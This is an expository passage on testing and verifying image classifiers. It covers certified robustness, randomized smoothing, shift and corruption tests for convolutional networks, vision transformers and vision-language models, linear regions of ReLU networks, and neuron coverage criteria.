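Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers of 2026 combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Network size alone doesn't prevent verification. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. Some of these properties let a single pixel change and others let every pixel change, but the description gives no radii, so the result doesn't show how large a neighbourhood a verifier can handle on a network of this size.

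The type of network matters too. On two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as today's large language models but have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 balls of radius 1/255, with 100 seconds for each. Another verifier, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the contest was unlikely to expose a false proof here. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. Verifiers can have bugs, and some of the contest's problems exist only to catch them.

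### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's insides. It replaces the network *f* with a new classifier *g*, whose answer is the one *f* gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard result. If the winning answer has probability *p* above one half, *g* gives the same answer everywhere within the L2 radius

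$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. With *p* = 0.99, it is 1.16.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the tester runs *f* on many noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate. The guarantee then holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the certified radius at that confidence is only about 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image.

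The certificate also applies only to *g*, not to *f*, so a car that relies on it has to run the network many times on each image while driving and take the vote. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so fewer images are classified correctly at small radii. Sun and colleagues ease this trade-off with a second smoothed network that chooses σ for each image. The proof requires σ to be constant throughout the certified ball, so they also certify the choice of σ, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up. On ImageNet, the method certified 17.1 per cent more images at radius 1 than earlier work, in relative terms, and took about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing.

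### How many images get a certificate

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that the classification stays the same throughout the ball. The table gives results for networks trained to make such proofs possible. CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten categories, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

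| Images | Ball | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

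Each row describes a separately trained network. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for a radius of eight levels gets 26 percentage points fewer ordinary images right than the one trained for two. Size helps on ImageNet at radius 1, where an earlier network with 51 million weights reached 14.2 per cent. It helps less at 36/255, where an earlier network with 86 million weights, trained on extra computer-generated images, reached 40.7 per cent, almost the same as the two-billion-weight network trained without them.

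These figures understate the networks' actual robustness. A ball without a proof may still be free of failures, and *LiST* gives the order as

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The last figure is too high because an attack may miss a failure. In the experiments that Ladner and colleagues describe for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 balls undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one network, it left 14.3 per cent undecided.

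### Covering the input domain with balls

In the braking example, four classes covered the whole input domain. A tester could hope to do the same with balls and certify each one. An L∞ ball with ε = 8/255 is a cube with sides of at most 16/255, inside a pixel space with sides of 1. Even if the balls fitted together with no overlap, the tester would need at least

$$\left(\frac{255}{16}\right)^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{181{,}000}$$

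The exact number for whole brightness levels is 16^150,528, slightly larger. Sixteen intervals of up to 17 levels cover each coordinate, so this many balls are enough. Fewer are not enough, because there are 16^150,528 images whose values are all multiples of 17, from 0 to 255. Any two of these images differ by at least 17 levels in at least one coordinate, so no ball of radius 8 contains both. A computer that had certified a billion balls per second since the Big Bang would have certified about 10^27 of them.

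Almost none of this space matters. An image with random pixel values looks like television static, and no road looks like that. Photographs probably fill only a thin part of pixel space, an idea known as the manifold hypothesis. Experience with verification supports this view. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined an Audi network that reads a camera image and suggests where the car should go next. They report that verification over the whole pixel cube always produced counterexamples far from anything seen in practice, such as images without texture, and that experts rejected them.

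But a tester who drops the pixel cube has to define what replaces it. Cheng and colleagues recorded the values of units near the network's output on training images from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. They enclosed these values in a simple geometric shape and verified the network only inside it. In the car, a monitor would raise a warning whenever a value fell outside. Nobody could write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a small extra network to recognise it. They proved that the main network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight there. The proof depends on the monitor and leaves out any right-hand bend that the extra network fails to recognise.

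Covering only real photographs would still take a large number of balls. If road scenes varied in just 30 independent ways, and covering each took 16 balls, covering every combination would take 16³⁰, or about 10³⁶.

### Constancy and correctness

An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains up to 17^150,528 different images, about 10^185,000. A certificate proves that the network's output is the same for all of them, a guarantee that testers of ordinary code usually lack for their classes, but it doesn't prove that the output is correct. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an unlimited certified radius around every photograph. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the output also matches the label a person gave to the image at the centre of the ball.

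The tester must also assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. In a photograph taken at night, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the road by eight brightness levels or fewer. The L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around that photograph then includes an image of the same road without the pedestrian, so a certificate that the network outputs "pedestrian" throughout the ball proves that it misclassifies the empty road.

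Downing and Bultan address the related problem of overlapping balls. If two test images with different labels have overlapping balls, no network can be locally robust around both, because the images in the overlap would need two different labels. They treat the overlap as uncertain and don't count failures inside it. This removes some false alarms, but it only works where the test set contains a close enough image with another label. With only a single photograph of the faint pedestrian, the method would not detect the problem.

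Balls also leave out changes that a driver would never notice. If a camera movement shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, every value along a sharp edge between road and pedestrian can change by 40 levels, which puts the new picture outside the ball.

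## Shifted, rotated and degraded copies of an image

A tester can define a class by the changes made to a photograph instead of by distance from it, so that the photograph and a copy shifted by one pixel belong to the same class. The class then contains every copy that a chosen set of changes can produce, such as all shifts of up to six pixels, provided the changes don't alter the correct label.

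### Metamorphic relations

If *T* is the set of changes, the class belonging to an image *x* and the requirement on a network *N* are

$$C_T(x)=\{t(x) : t\in T\} \qquad\qquad N(t(x)) = N(x)\ \text{ for all } t\in T$$

The requirement is a metamorphic relation, a rule that connects the outputs for two or more related inputs. A tester can check it without knowing the images' correct labels, for example by running the network on a million unlabelled road photographs and a shifted copy of each, then counting the disagreements. If a photograph and its copy have the same correct label but the network labels them differently, at least one answer is wrong. As with certificates, agreement doesn't prove the answers are correct.

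Some tasks need a more general relation, *N*(*t*(*x*)) = *r*(*N*(*x*)), where *r* is the change the output should undergo. If a network draws a box around each pedestrian and the picture moves one pixel to the right, the boxes should move too. If the tester mirrors a "turn left" sign, the answer should become "turn right".

Whether these classes partition the input domain depends on *T*. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. A second shift can undo the first, and two shifts in a row make another shift, so "is a cyclic shift of" is an equivalence relation. Its classes don't overlap, and each has at most 224 × 224 = 50,176 members. If the tester allows only shifts of up to six pixels, the relation is no longer transitive. Blurring isn't symmetric, because blurring a blurred picture again doesn't restore the sharp one. Most practical classes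 of this kind are therefore built around one photograph, as balls are, but they can be far smaller. There are only 13 × 13 = 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, so a tester can run them all.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides each of its small sets of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. If the image shifts by one pixel, the sums also shift by one pixel, except for effects at the edges. This is called shift-equivariance. If the network ends by averaging each set's sums over all positions, the averages don't change, which is called shift-invariance. By this reasoning, a convolutional network should satisfy the metamorphic relation automatically.

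It usually doesn't, because of downsampling. To save computation, networks repeatedly reduce the number of positions, often by max-pooling, which keeps the largest number from each small group. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with eight numbers, here with a cyclic shift to the left:

| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
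| Pairs | (0,0) (1,1) (0,0) (1,1) | (0,1) (1,0) (0,1) (1,0) |
| Largest of each pair | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

The average of the output doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the input contains the same pattern.

Max-pooling can be split into two steps. The first takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. This step is shift-equivariant, meaning that its output shifts along with the input. The second step, called striding or subsampling, keeps only every second number, which breaks this property. Before the shift it keeps 0 1 0 1, and after the shift it keeps the numbers it previously discarded, 1 1 1 1.

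This effect is called aliasing. It also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards, because the camera takes too few pictures per second to follow the spokes. According to the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency.

A shift of two positions does no harm in the example because the pairs line up again. When a network has several downsampling layers, their factors multiply. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) give a total factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so only one shift in 60², or 3,600, is certain to be harmless.

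Zhang's remedy is to blur the row before subsampling. If each number in 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the layer outputs ½ 1 ½ 1 for the original and ¾ ¾ ¾ ¾ for the shifted input. The rows still differ, but both average ¾, so a network that ends with an average over all positions would give the same output for both. In a deep network this only partly solves the problem, because functions such as ReLU introduce new high frequencies after each blur. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) notes that Zhang's layer reduces aliasing but is not strictly shift-equivariant.

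### The first measurements

Azulay and Weiss tested six ready-made convolutional networks, each on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In one procedure they cut a random square out of a photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and moved the square by one pixel diagonally. In another they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. They did not search for harmful shifts.

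Three of the six networks came from the same software library. They changed their answer for 6 to 7 per cent of the photographs in the cropping test and for 18 to 20 per cent on the black background. A ResNet50 from another library, with the same basic design as one of the three, changed its answer for 14 and 29 per cent. A tester therefore can't assume that a result for one set of weights holds for another, even when the architecture is nominally the same.

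Azulay and Weiss anticipate the objection that small photographs on black backgrounds are unlike most of the training images. Developers train such networks on randomly cropped and resized copies, which teaches them to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble the training set. The cropping test closely follows the training procedure, so the 6 per cent there shows that unusual pictures aren't the only cause of the problem. Azulay and Weiss also found evidence for aliasing when they trained classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. Classifiers on early layers changed their answer in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and the share rose with depth.

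Zhang measured consistency, the share of images that receive the same answer after two different random shifts. For ResNet50, the strongest blur raised consistency by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6. The blurs also raised accuracy on unshifted images by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, looked for the worst member of a class of rotated and shifted copies. They found that following the slope of the network's error, as attacks on pixel values usually do, can't reliably find the worst rotation or shift. A tester should not take a failed attack of this kind as evidence that the class is safe. The tester can try a grid of copies instead, because each copy depends on only an angle and two distances. Twenty-one angles combined with the 169 shifts make 3,549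 copies. They also report that training on randomly changed copies helped relatively little, whereas training against the worst copies and combining the network's answers for several copies helped significantly.

### Corruptions and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, extended the idea to damage such as noise, blur, bad weather and compression. Their data set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet photographs, 75 combinations in total. Their score compares a network with AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. If *E* is the error rate for corruption type *c* at severity *s*, then

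$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{network}}_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}} \qquad\qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the images at the five levels of fog, and a newer network misclassifies 20, 30, 40, 50 and 70 per cent. The newer network's corruption error for fog is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, 210/350, or 60 per cent. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this error over all 15 types of corruption.

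Because mCE is an average, it can hide a serious weakness to one type of corruption. A network with a corruption error of 40 per cent on fourteen types and 150 per cent on the fifteenth still gets an mCE of 47 per cent. A network can also improve its mCE by making fewer mistakes on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, relative to their clean accuracy, classifiers had hardly become more robust between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet networks.

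*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a later objection that such benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications, because they test each corrupted image as if the model had never encountered that kind of corruption before. A car that drives through fog for an hour receives thousands of foggy images and could adjust to them.

### Shift tests on vision transformers

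Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. With 16-pixel patches, this downsamples the image by 16 in one step. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) compared three versions of XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers, on ImageNet. The adaptive version chooses which positions to keep when subsampling based on the content. In the eight-number example, the rule "keep whichever half has the larger sum" would give 1 1 1 1 before and after the shift. The alias-free version filters out high frequencies wherever downsampling or a nonlinear function would cause aliasing.

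| XCiT-Small version | Correct | Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a half-pixel shift | Correct for all 169 whole-pixel shifts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The columns for correct answers directly test the uniformity hypothesis. The ordinary network classifies 82.0 per cent of the images correctly and 70.9 per cent correctly at every shift, so about one correctly classified image in seven has a shifted copy on which the network fails. For the alias-free version, it is about one in 160. The adaptive version passes every whole-pixel test but changes its answer for 6 per cent of images after a half-pixel shift, so testing every point on a grid does not guarantee correct behaviour between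 the points.

These shifts are cyclic, which a moving camera never produces. Michaeli and Soudry also moved the cropping window, so that part of the scene left the picture and new parts entered. The alias-free version was again the most robust, while a standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy. The alias-free version took seven times as long to train as the ordinary one, which may explain why such designs are not standard.

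*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) modified VGG-16, an older network, by replacing its last layers, which have separate weights for each position, with an average over all positions. On a subset of ImageNet with 160 categories, the average relative loss under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The small remaining losses rose and fell in step with the pooling grid.

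### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and produce a written answer. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested eleven of them with 42 kinds of change at three severities and seven simple changes such as mirroring, 133 settings in all. Most of their results are averages over nine of the models. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, typically 65 to 90 per cent of the mild corruptions cost a model no more than one percentage point of accuracy. A few changes did much more damage:

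| Change to the picture | Average loss of accuracy on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Strong change in brightness | 1.6 points |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 points |
| Mild glass blur (as if through frosted glass) | 8.1 points |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 points |
| Turning the picture upside down | 10.3 points |

Resampling the picture to a higher resolution caused the largest drop, up to 34 points at the highest severity. Saxena and colleagues suspect that resampling and small distortions disturb the contents of the patches, whereas noise or compression leaves the spatial layout intact, but they haven't tested this.

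Glass blur did more harm at the mild setting than at the two stronger ones, so it would be wrong to test only the strongest setting and assume that weaker ones are easier, as boundary value analysis would suggest.

On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, the losses were mostly smaller, but the pictures added only 11.9 points of accuracy, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. A model that doesn't use the picture satisfies every metamorphic relation about pictures, so a tester should also measure accuracy with the picture removed, as Saxena and colleagues did.

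In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) examine the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. If the correct option falls from 90 to 40 per cent and still leads, accuracy registers no change. Their test set, BENCH-C, has 849 questions, 19 types of corruption and five severities. For each answer they compute the gap between the model's confidence and the result:

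$$C = \big|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer is correct}\} - \text{probability of the chosen option}\,\big|$$

In this example, *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Sui and colleagues state that mild corruption can raise accuracy while damaging these probabilities. Their averages support the claim about damage better than the claim about accuracy. Over all corruptions, accuracy fell for each of the 13 models, by 4 to 11.5 points. Corruption turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 12.0 per cent of cases and a wrong answer into a correct one in 4.8 per cent. Some gains are expected when corruption changes answers almost at random, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can change to the correct option. Where the answer stayed correct, *C* rose by only 0.019 on average, so there was hidden damage, but it was small. They selected the questions for their sensitivity to corruption, so none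 of these rates describes ordinary use.

These results can be compared only loosely with those of 2018, because the tasks and procedures differ. Where designers dealt with aliasing, the share of images whose answer changes after a shift has fallen from as many as 29 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, but ordinary transformers are still sensitive to shifts. The vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested mostly cope with noise, compression and changes of brightness, but not with resampling, distortion and mirroring. Those models have openly available weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Rehman and Shafique (2026) report that in *BRUCE*, a benchmark of chemistry and mathematics questions with pictures, greater ability on clean pictures does not reliably predict robustness as corruption increases.

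### Changes that alter the correct answer

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, but an 8 is still an 8. Rotated by 90 degrees, the 6 has no obvious label. Whether a change preserves the label therefore depends on the image too, and a person has to judge the unclear cases. The metamorphic relation saves the tester from labelling each image, but the tester still needs an oracle to decide which changes preserve the label.

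Saxena and colleagues mirrored pictures without changing the expected answers. If a question asks which of two objects is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Part of the 6.9-point loss may therefore come from correct answers.

Fog can remove the information needed to label an image. Suppose a pedestrian differs from the road by 40 brightness levels, and simulated fog replaces 90 per cent of every pixel value with a uniform grey. The difference shrinks to 4 levels. At 99 per cent it is 0.4, and rounding to whole levels can erase the pedestrian from the image completely, although the pedestrian is still on the road. The right response is then a warning that the camera can't see, like the sensor fault that the braking function reports for impossible speeds. A benchmark that accepts only the original label would mark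 this warning as wrong. Rehman and Shafique, for example, crop diagrams progressively from one side and record a failure when a previously correct answer becomes wrong, even if the missing part contained the evidence.

The tester must therefore decide how strong a corruption may be, and the benchmarks are little help in choosing. Saxena and colleagues set their own severities, even for corruptions that ImageNet-C already contained, so "low" in one benchmark need not match "low" in another. The mCE gives all five severities equal weight, although light fog is presumably more common than dense fog on most roads. A developer could instead measure fog as visibility in metres and weight the results by how often each visibility occurs in use. The score would then estimate a failure rate, if the simulated fog resembles real fog.

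### From nineteen corruptions to a twentieth

Suppose a network passes tests with 19 types of corruption. If a tester had drawn those types at random from all the types that occur in use, the formula for random testing would apply, with types instead of inputs. The tester could then be 95 per cent confident that the network fails on at most about 15 per cent of types.

But nobody has a list of all corruptions to draw from, and researchers tend to choose ones that they can easily simulate. Many of these are also similar to one another. The 19 types in BENCH-C belong to five families: photometric changes, blur, noise, weather and digital artefacts. If the members of each family always passed or failed together, the 19 tests would count as only five, and the limit would rise from 15 to 45 per cent.

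None of these families is devoted to geometric changes. Passing tests on 19 corruption types gives almost no evidence that a model can handle an upside-down picture. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, turning images upside down hurt performance on MMBench more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity.

A tester has more reason to generalise from a result when the network's design explains it. The alias-free network keeps its answer under nearly all the shifts tested because its layers are designed so that their outputs shift with the input, and the same reasoning applies to untested shifts. There is no comparable reason to expect similar results for fog, rain and a dirty lens.

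## The linear regions inside a ReLU network

A ReLU network divides its input domain into groups without the tester having to decide how far each one reaches. If the tester counts every ReLU as a branch, Cantone's same-path relation puts two images in the same group when they switch the same units on and off. Every image belongs to exactly one group, and a single run of the network identifies which one. Balls and sets of altered copies, by contrast, overlap, and the tester has to choose their extent.

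### A network with three units

For a given input, the activation pattern lists which units are on (their output is positive) and which are off (their output is zero). An activation region is the set of all inputs with the same pattern. As an example, take a network that receives two brightness values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It answers "yes" if its score *s* is positive and "no" otherwise:

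$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)\qquad h_3=\max(0,\;x_2-0.25)$$

$$s = h_1-2h_2+h_3$$

All three units are on where *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1, *x*₁ > *x*₂ and *x*₂ > 0.25. In that region no unit replaces its sum with zero, so the network computes

$$s=(x_1+x_2-1)-2(x_1-x_2)+(x_2-0.25)=-x_1+4x_2-1.25$$

This is an affine formula, a fixed multiple of each input plus a constant. The other regions have their own formulas.

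| Units on | Example input | Score throughout the region | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | no |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.5) | *x*₂ − 0.25 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.1) | −2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | no |
| 2 and 3 | (0.5, 0.3) | −2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 0.25 | yes or no |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, 0.9) | *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 1.25 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | −*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 1 | no |
| all three | (0.9, 0.5) | −*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 1.25 | yes or no |

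Three units have eight possible on/off patterns, but no input turns on unit 1 alone. When unit 3 is off, *x*₂ is at most 0.25, and when unit 2 is off, *x*₁ is at most *x*₂. If both are off, *x*₁ + *x*₂ is therefore at most 0.5, but unit 1 is on only when this sum is above 1.

A linear region is a set of inputs on which the whole network follows one affine formula. In this example, the seven linear regions are the seven activation regions, but the two can differ. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in earlier papers that don't always give the same count. One network in their paper, with two inputs and six hidden units, has seven activation regions, two of them without any area. Several neighbouring regions share a formula, so under three of the definitions it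 has only three linear regions. Activation regions are the more practical classes for testing, because a tester can find out which one an image belongs to with a single run of the network.

### The largest possible number of regions

Each unit in the example switches on or off along a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two parts. The second crosses the first and adds two more, and the third crosses both and adds three, which makes seven. A network with several layers multiplies such counts. Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, quote an upper bound that Guido Montúfar published in 2017. For a network with *n* inputs and *L* hidden layers of *n*₁, …, *n*_L units, the number of linear regions is at most

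$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}\ \sum_{j=0}^{d_l}\binom{n_l}{j},\qquad d_l=\min(n,n_1,\dots,n_l)$$

For two inputs and one layer of three units, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. With 100 units in one layer and at least 100 inputs, the sum counts every subset of the 100 units, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A network reaches this number if each unit switches on when its own pixel is brighter than 0.5, because the pixels can then produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

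Montúfar and three colleagues had shown in 2014 that depth can make the number of regions grow exponentially. Their construction folds the input. The function 2·max(0, *x*) − 4·max(0, *x* − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, so the next layer receives every value twice. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, produce 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1. Twenty units in a single layer can produce at most 21. Their general lower bound for the best choice of weights, when every layer has at least *n* units, is

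$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor\frac{n_l}{n}\right\rfloor^{n}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{n_L}{j}$$

Few networks have such carefully chosen weights. In 2019, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed that for random weights, under certain reasonable conditions, the expected number of regions is at most roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. In their experiments this remained true during training. For two inputs and ten layers of 20 units, the figures are very far apart:

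| Two inputs, ten layers of 20 units | Number of regions |
|---|---|
| Upper bound | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Lower bound for the best weights | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for typical weights | 40,000 |

A tester might manage 40,000 tests, but for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate allows more linear regions than anyone could test. The exponent in the estimate is the number of inputs, and such an image has 150,528.

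### Counting and measuring regions

A tester would like to know how many linear regions a network has. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, which no known method does quickly for large cases. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. Unless widely held assumptions about computation are wrong, no fast method can even estimate the number to within an exponential factor.

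With one hidden layer, it is easy to check whether a network has more than one linear region. Units that switch at the same place can cancel each other's bends. For example, max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) is *x*, a straight line. An algorithm therefore groups the units by where they switch and checks whether the bends in each group cancel.

Researchers have instead measured regions close to real data. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images and counted the regions in part of the plane passing through three images from different categories. A classifier of handwritten digits had 12,817 regions there, and a classifier of clothing had 78,178. The number of regions was a poor guide to accuracy. On the clothing images, a network trained by another supervised method had only 41,413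 regions but an accuracy of 82.0 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent for the classifier with 78,178 regions.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure density instead of a count. They add small random amounts to the constants of the units, which shifts the boundaries between regions. If 𝓑 is the set of all boundaries and *B*(*x*, *r*) is the L2 ball of radius *r* around an image *x*, the density is

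$$f(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{area of }\mathcal{B}\text{ inside }B(x,r)\big]}{\text{volume of }B(x,r)}$$

With two inputs, this is the expected length of boundary per unit of area. The network's local complexity is the average of *f* over the data. Patel and Montúfar proved that a low local complexity limits how much the network's output can vary across the data. Their result helps explain a 2024 experiment by Humayun and colleagues, in which the number of regions near the data dropped late in training while the network became more resistant to adversarial examples. As with certified balls, an output that varies little can still be wrong.

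### Regions as test classes

Equivalence partitioning would require at least one test in every region. The standard test set for the clothing images has 10,000 pictures, which can reach at most 10,000 regions, but Muthivhi and van Zyl found 78,178 regions in a small part of one plane. Testing would miss almost every region of a network for large photographs.

Even testing one input from every region could miss failures. In the example network, the inputs (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) both switch on all three units, so they are in the same region. Their scores are 0.15 and −0.15, so the network answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If the correct answer is the same for both, the network is wrong on one of them, and testing only the other would not reveal the failure. The uniformity hypothesis can therefore fail within a region, even though the network applies the same formula to every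 input in it.

The argument that ordinary code is nearly uniform along each path doesn't carry over to a classifier, because it relies on the tester seeing the computed number, and a classifier reports only which score is highest. A slightly wrong formula therefore still gives the right answer in much of its region. If a specification stated the required score as an affine formula, three tests that don't lie on one line would show whether the example network was right in a whole region. Nobody can write such a specification for photographs, and even with one, a 224 by 224 color image would require 150,529 tests in every region.

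Regions are more useful for proofs. An affine formula on a bounded region reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners. The region where only units 2 and 3 are on is a triangle, and the scores at its corners are 0, 0.25 and −1, so the answer must change somewhere inside it. The branch-and-bound verifiers described earlier also rely on formulas becoming affine once they fix which units are on. A later section covers work that partitions a convolutional network's image space to estimate the errors that remain after testing.

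### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary code also face too many paths to try them all, so they settle for executing every statement or branch. The first comparable measure for neural networks was neuron coverage, which Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with their tool DeepXplore. A unit counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* for at least one test:

$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\text{number of units whose output exceeds } t \text{ in at least one test}}{\text{number of units}}$$

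DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task. It alters images until the networks disagree, while also trying to activate units that no earlier test has activated. The disagreement acts as the oracle, since at least one of the networks must be wrong. Pei and colleagues measured unit activation instead of code coverage because, in their experiments, ten random inputs executed all of a network's code but left most of its units inactive.

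In the example network with *t* = 0, the input (0.9, 0.5) activates all three units, so one test gives 100 per cent neuron coverage but covers only one of the seven linear regions.

DeepTest, which Yuchi Tian and colleagues published in 2018, applies neuron coverage to networks that steer cars. It alters road photographs, for example by adding rain or fog, and checks whether the steering angle stays roughly the same. Tian and colleagues assume that inputs with similar neuron coverage belong to the same equivalence class, meaning that the network behaves similarly on them. This applies the uniformity hypothesis to groups much coarser than activation regions. The inputs (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1) each activate one unit of the example network, so both have a neuron coverage of one-third, but the network answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Even inputs that activate the same units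 can get opposite answers, as (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) do.

Tian and colleagues examined whether coverage was related to the steering angle and direction. This is evidence about what the network does, but the network can output the same steering angle for roads that need different ones.

### Finer criteria

In response, Lei Ma and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure in 2018. They divided the range of each unit's output on the training data into *k* sections, often 1,000. Their *k*-multisection coverage is the share of the sections across all units that the tests reach. Each test reaches at most one section per unit, so full coverage needs at least *k* tests. Two related measures, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage, are based on outputs outside the range seen in training, and the second counts only outputs above that range.

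Ma and colleagues later developed DeepCT, which considers combinations of units in the same layer. For each pair of units, the tests should produce all four combinations of on and off, and the same rule can be extended to groups of three or more. The example network has three pairs, so there are 12 combinations. The inputs (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.3), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2) produce all 12, because each test produces one combination for every pair. Testers call such a set a covering array. But none of these four tests switches on all three units, so full coverage of pairs misses a region where the answer changes.

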